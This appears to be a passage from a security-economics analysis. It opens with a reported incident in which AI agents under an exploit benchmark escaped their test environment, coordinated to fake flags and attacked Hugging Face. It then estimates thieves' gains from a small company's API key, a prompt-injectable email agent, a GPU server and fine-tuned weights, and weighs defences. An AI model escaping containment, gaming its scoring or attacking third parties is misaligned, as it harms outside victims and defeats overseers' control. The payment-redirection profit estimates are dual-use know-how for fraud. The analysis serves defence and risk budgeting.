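In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large attack that stood to make them no money. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents turn software flaws into working exploits. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a practice system. Some agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports OpenAI's first explanation, that the models were looking for the test's solutions so they could cheat.

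METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reached a different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. About 700 of them joined the attack.

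As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, so even a successful attack would have gained them nothing.

A price-based estimate would have missed this attack because the expected revenue was zero. Costs didn't deter the agents either, since OpenAI was paying for the computing. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Making Hugging Face's data harder to resell would not have prevented this attack, though it might deter a thief.

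The agents were still responding to an incentive, since they were trying to get a passing score and could only get one on an impossible task by cheating. If the gain in the payoff formula is a score instead of money, their behaviour looks like ordinary substitution. But nobody could have predicted from market prices how much effort they would put into getting that score, or whom they would attack in the process.

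The incident also weakens the claim that real attackers stick to simple methods. OpenAI said its models used a zero-day and combined several flaws. Human attackers often avoid such work because skilled labour is expensive, but hundreds of agents could do it without wages.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it relied heavily on what it calls "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse the records. It says it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

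### Thefts nobody sees or reports

Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Spies try to stay hidden, and Mandiant's espionage cases had lasted a median of 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for all cases. Some espionage is presumably never discovered, so breach statistics probably overstate ransomware's share of attacks and understate espionage's. That includes any theft of model weights, which can go unnoticed because the owner still has the original.

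The figures on how attackers got in are also incomplete. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Mandiant's shares count only cases in which investigators could identify the method. Intrusions that used one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of how the attackers got in may be gone. Suppose investigators can identify the method in 60 of 100 intrusions, and 32% of those 60 began with an exploit. The share for all 100 could then be anywhere from 19% to 59%. If the attackers who hide best also use exploits most, the true share is higher than 32%.

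Attacks look rarer than they are because some victims don't disclose them. The average loss may also look too large, because small losses are easier to hide. Criminals' own claims inflate the number of attacks, and *Episode 188* of CIS's security podcast recommends "a healthy dose of distrust" towards attackers' lists of victims.

Security vendors have a reason to publicise attacks that their products can stop, which makes those attacks look more common and profitable than they are. AI companies have a reason to play down incidents involving their own systems and to publicise thefts by their rivals. *Failure got cheap* reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs at the end of July and found three incidents. In one, a model got into the systems of a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. Other developers may have similar incidents in logs they haven't checked.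 The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such cases and trace their causes.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence that no attack happened if an attack would probably have become public. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a particular model's weights, and that such a theft would stay secret 80% of the time. If no theft is reported, the chance falls only to about 17%. For a ransomware attack with the same starting chance that would stay secret only 10% of the time, it would fall to about 2%.

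## A worked estimate for one company

This estimate uses an invented software company with 50 employees and $10 million in annual revenue. The company has an API key with a monthly spending limit, an email agent that helps with its accounts, a rented server with eight graphics chips, and an open-weight model that it has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its customer-support records.

Each input below is labeled measured, inferred or assumed. A measured input comes from a published price or a count of real cases. An inferred input is based on a measurement of something similar. An assumed input is a number chosen for the example. In the low case everything goes badly for the attacker, and in the high case everything goes well.

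Each estimate is the gain from one successful theft, minus the cost of failed attempts on similar companies. It leaves out the expected penalty. An expected penalty of $1,000 per theft, as in the earlier example, would wipe out the smallest gains, but a thief who robs hundreds of companies is unlikely to be punished separately for each one.

### The API key

The company has set a limit of $2,000 a month and normally spends $500, which leaves $1,500 for a thief. The likely buyer is a relay service.

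| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit used each month | $750 | $1,500 | $1,500 | Assumed |
| Months before the company cancels the key | 1 | 1 | 12 | Assumed |
| Resale price as a share of the official price | 3% | 10% | 50% | Inferred from resellers' advertised prices |
| Share left after unsold tokens and running costs | 72% | 72% | 72% | Assumed |
| Cost of getting the key | $20 | $5 | $1 | Assumed |
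| **Attacker's gain** | **−$4** | **$103** | **$6,479** | |

Leaked keys can keep working for much longer than a year. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested leaked keys and passwords that still worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. A key that a thief uses heavily would probably not last as long.

The consultancy KPMG says stealing a key costs a fraudster "virtually nothing", which fits the low costs in the table but isn't a measurement. The cheapest substitute for a stolen key is the free credit that comes with new cloud accounts. Fifteen accounts with $100 each would provide the same $1,500, so a reseller has little reason to pay much for this key.

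### The email agent

The agent reads incoming mail and can change the bank details the company keeps for each supplier. If a hostile email gets it to replace a supplier's details with a thief's, the company's next payment to that supplier goes to the thief. The thief doesn't need to find a buyer but does need a way to launder the money.

Nobody has good figures for this kind of theft, so this estimate uses losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hijacked email accounts to redirect payments. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), based on about 38,000 paid insurance claims in the United States, supports a median direct loss of $50,000. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint. The average is higher than the median because a few thefts are very large.

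| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected | $5,000 | $50,000 | $123,000 | Low assumed, others inferred |
| Share that no bank freezes | 42% | 100% | 100% | Low inferred, others assumed |
| Share left after paying money mules | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumed |
| Chance that the agent obeys | 0.625% | 0.625% | 50% | Inferred from tests of other agents |
| Chance that the company then pays | 10% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
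| Cost of each attempt | $10 | $10 | $10 | Assumed |
| Cost per successful theft | $16,000 | $3,200 | $22 | Calculated |
| **Attacker's gain** | **−$15,370** | **$21,800** | **$86,078** | |

The 42% is the share left after the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze 58% of the money in the 3,900 fraud cases where it tried. The middle case doesn't subtract recovered money, because Verizon assumes that its claims come mostly from victims who didn't get all their money back. Subtracting recoveries could therefore count them twice.

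An attacker could send the false bank details to a person in the accounts department instead of to the agent. Criminals already do this, so the agent adds to their income only if it is easier to fool than the staff or cheaper to reach.

### The rented server

A thief can use the chips to mine cryptocurrency or rent them out. The company rents Nvidia H100 chips from Amazon's cloud service for $5.97 an hour each, but a thief would have to charge far less. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the same chip for $1.49 an hour elsewhere. A customer who can rent legally at that price will want a discount on a stolen server that may disappear at any moment.

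| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Mining | Resale | Resale | Assumed |
| Chip-hours sold per day | none | 96 | 192 | Assumed |
| Cheapest legal price per chip-hour | not used | $1.49 | $1.49 | Measured |
| Thief's price as a share of that | not used | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
| Income per day | $8 | $36 | $143 | Low assumed, others calculated |
| Days before discovery | 2 | 14 | 90 | Middle inferred from Mandiant's cases, others assumed |
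| Cost of the break-in | $100 | $50 | $10 | Assumed |
| **Attacker's gain** | **−$84** | **$451** | **$12,864** | |

The table assumes the server is carelessly configured, so an attacker needs no new exploit. It leaves out any credentials stored there, which could be worth more than the chip time.

### The fine-tuned weights

All the inputs for the value of the weights are assumptions, because there seem to be no public prices for a small company's fine-tuned model. The base model is free, so a thief gains only from the extra training, which cost the company $60,000 including data preparation. A competitor is the only plausible user of the stolen weights.

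In the middle case, a competitor could copy the model's behaviour through its answers for $10,000, so it would pay no more than that for the file. The thief spends $500 on the theft and has a 10% chance of finding a competitor willing to buy stolen goods, so the expected gain is $500. In the low case, there is no buyer and the thief loses the $500.

The high case is different because the competitor commissions the theft itself. The model serves only the company's staff, so the competitor can't query it and saves the full $60,000. A targeted theft costs $5,000, leaving a gain of $55,000. The copy never stops working, but a better free model could make it obsolete within months.

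### The results together

| Asset | Low | Middle | High | Victim's loss, middle case | Nearest software bounty | Middle-case thefts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | −$4 | $103 | $6,479 | $2,000 | $40,000 for LiteLLM, a gateway that stores keys | 389 |
| Email agent | −$15,370 | $21,800 | $86,078 | $75,000 | up to $20,000 from Google for an attack on a user's account | 1 |
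| Rented server | −$84 | $451 | $12,864 | $33,000 | $40,000 for Ollama, an inference server | 89 |
| Fine-tuned weights | −$500 | $500 | $55,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 from 0DIN for extracting weights | 30 |

The victim's loss includes an assumed $500 of staff time for the key and $25,000 for investigating each of the other thefts. The $25,000 is Verizon's median cost for incident response, and is probably high for a small company because insurers pay nothing for incidents below the deductible. The loss from the server theft also includes about $8,000 of chip time at Amazon's price.

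The email agent provides 95% of the attacker's total gain in the middle cases. That total is about 17% of the company's total loss. Verizon found that money taken by attackers made up about a quarter of known losses, but its figure doesn't deduct the attackers' costs, so the two percentages are roughly consistent.

A bounty is a poor measure of what an attacker gains from one company because it pays for a flaw that may affect every user of a product. A thief with a LiteLLM exploit would need 389 keys like this one to make $40,000. That might be easy if the exploit works on thousands of servers, but it would be impossible if only this company were vulnerable.

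### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Asset | Most influential input | Gain at its low value | Gain at its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Total credit used before the key is cancelled | $49 | $1,291 |
| Email agent | Size of the redirected payment | −$700 | $58,300 |
| Rented server | Days before discovery | $22 | $3,168 |
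| Fine-tuned weights | Chance of finding a user | −$500 | $9,500 |

The company has some control over the first three of these. The price of chip time is the best-measured input, but it matters much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40%, and another rise of that size would add only $200 to the middle estimate of the gain from the server.

The cost of an attempt hardly matters for the key or the server, but it can determine whether the email attack is profitable. If researching each company and writing the email cost $100 instead of $10, the attacker would lose $7,000 in the middle case.

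The chance that the agent obeys also matters more than the table suggests. Suppose the thief sends the email to 1,000 similar companies. If the chance is 0.625%, about three companies pay and the thief makes about $68,000. If it is 50%, 250 pay and the thief makes $6.2 million. The gain per success rises by only 14%, but there are 80 times as many successes. Nobody has measured how often agents in ordinary use obey such emails, so the $21,800 gain per success is little help in estimating how much thieves as a group could make.

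### What three defences change

The company's spending cap already removes most of the key's value to a thief. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small software business whose usual bill was $180 a month until a thief ran up $82,314 in 48 hours. At the middle resale price, a thief would gain about $5,900 from a key like that, compared with $103 from this company's capped key. Lowering the cap to $600 would leave only $100 of spare credit and cut the gain to $2, but the company's own product would then stop working in any busy month.

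A cap gives less protection against a thief who can remove it, so the company should make sure the key can't be used to change the cap and should restrict who can change it.

Shorter-lived keys would mainly reduce the gain in the high case. If each key expired after an hour, a thief could no longer use the spare credit every month for a year, and the high gain would fall from $6,479 to $539. A fast thief would lose nothing in the middle case, because at the speed of the Jet Night incident, $1,500 of credit would last less than a minute. Short lifetimes work much better against thieves who find old keys in public code. If nine out of ten stolen keys had expired before the thief tried them, the middle gain would average $6 per key.

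Narrower permissions have the largest effect in dollars on the email agent, because a thief can steal the most through it. Suppose the agent can redirect payments of up to $5,000 in total, and a person has to confirm anything above that with the supplier by phone. The thief's middle-case takings fall from $25,000 to $2,500, which is less than the $3,200 cost of a successful theft. Any limit below $6,400 makes the attack unprofitable in the middle case. In the high case, the agent is so easy to fool that the thief still makes about $3,500 under the $5,000 limit.

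The company could also stop the agent from changing bank details at all, but an attacker who got it to leak mail could still learn which invoices were due and send the staff a convincing fake invoice. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports insurance data in which just over half of the fraudulent transfers began with a compromised mailbox. Attackers used that access to intercept transactions or alter payment details.

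### Setting a bounty or a budget

These estimates can help the company decide what to protect first, and whether a defence makes an attack unprofitable. To decide how much to spend, it also needs its own expected loss:

**expected loss per year = chance of a successful attack in a year × loss if it succeeds**

In the same insurance data, 0.42% of policyholders made a claim for a fraudulent transfer each year. If that rate applied to the email agent, the expected loss would be 0.42% of $75,000, or $315 a year. The company shouldn't pay more than that for a report that removes the risk for a year, even though a thief could make $21,800 from the flaw. The agent's vendor has a better reason to pay, because 1,000 such customers would together expect to lose $315,000 a year.

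The $315 estimate could easily be far too low. The claim rate covers companies that mostly had no such agent, and the $75,000 is based on a median, which doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses. Verizon puts the median loss across all its claims at $83,000 but says the average would be in seven figures, at least 12 times as much. In the worst 2.5% of small-business claims, losses exceeded 7% of annual revenue, which would be $700,000 for this company. A company that couldn't survive such a loss has reason to spend more than its expected loss on protection or insurance.

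Neither the attacker's gain nor the company's loss includes most of the harm to other people. Suppose a reseller's customer uses the $1,500 of stolen credit to write 150,000 scam messages, and one in 10,000 persuades someone to send $2,000. Fifteen people lose a total of $30,000, nearly 300 times the $103 that the reseller makes. A better spending cap would protect those people too, but the company has no financial reason to count their losses when it decides how much to spend on protection.

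The email agent could also expose employees' private lives. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. Without human help, a model found personal information that a criminal could use for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee. A separate search of the same emails for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100. An employee who pays a blackmailer may never tell the company, in which case the payment wouldn't appear in its losses or in an insurance claim.
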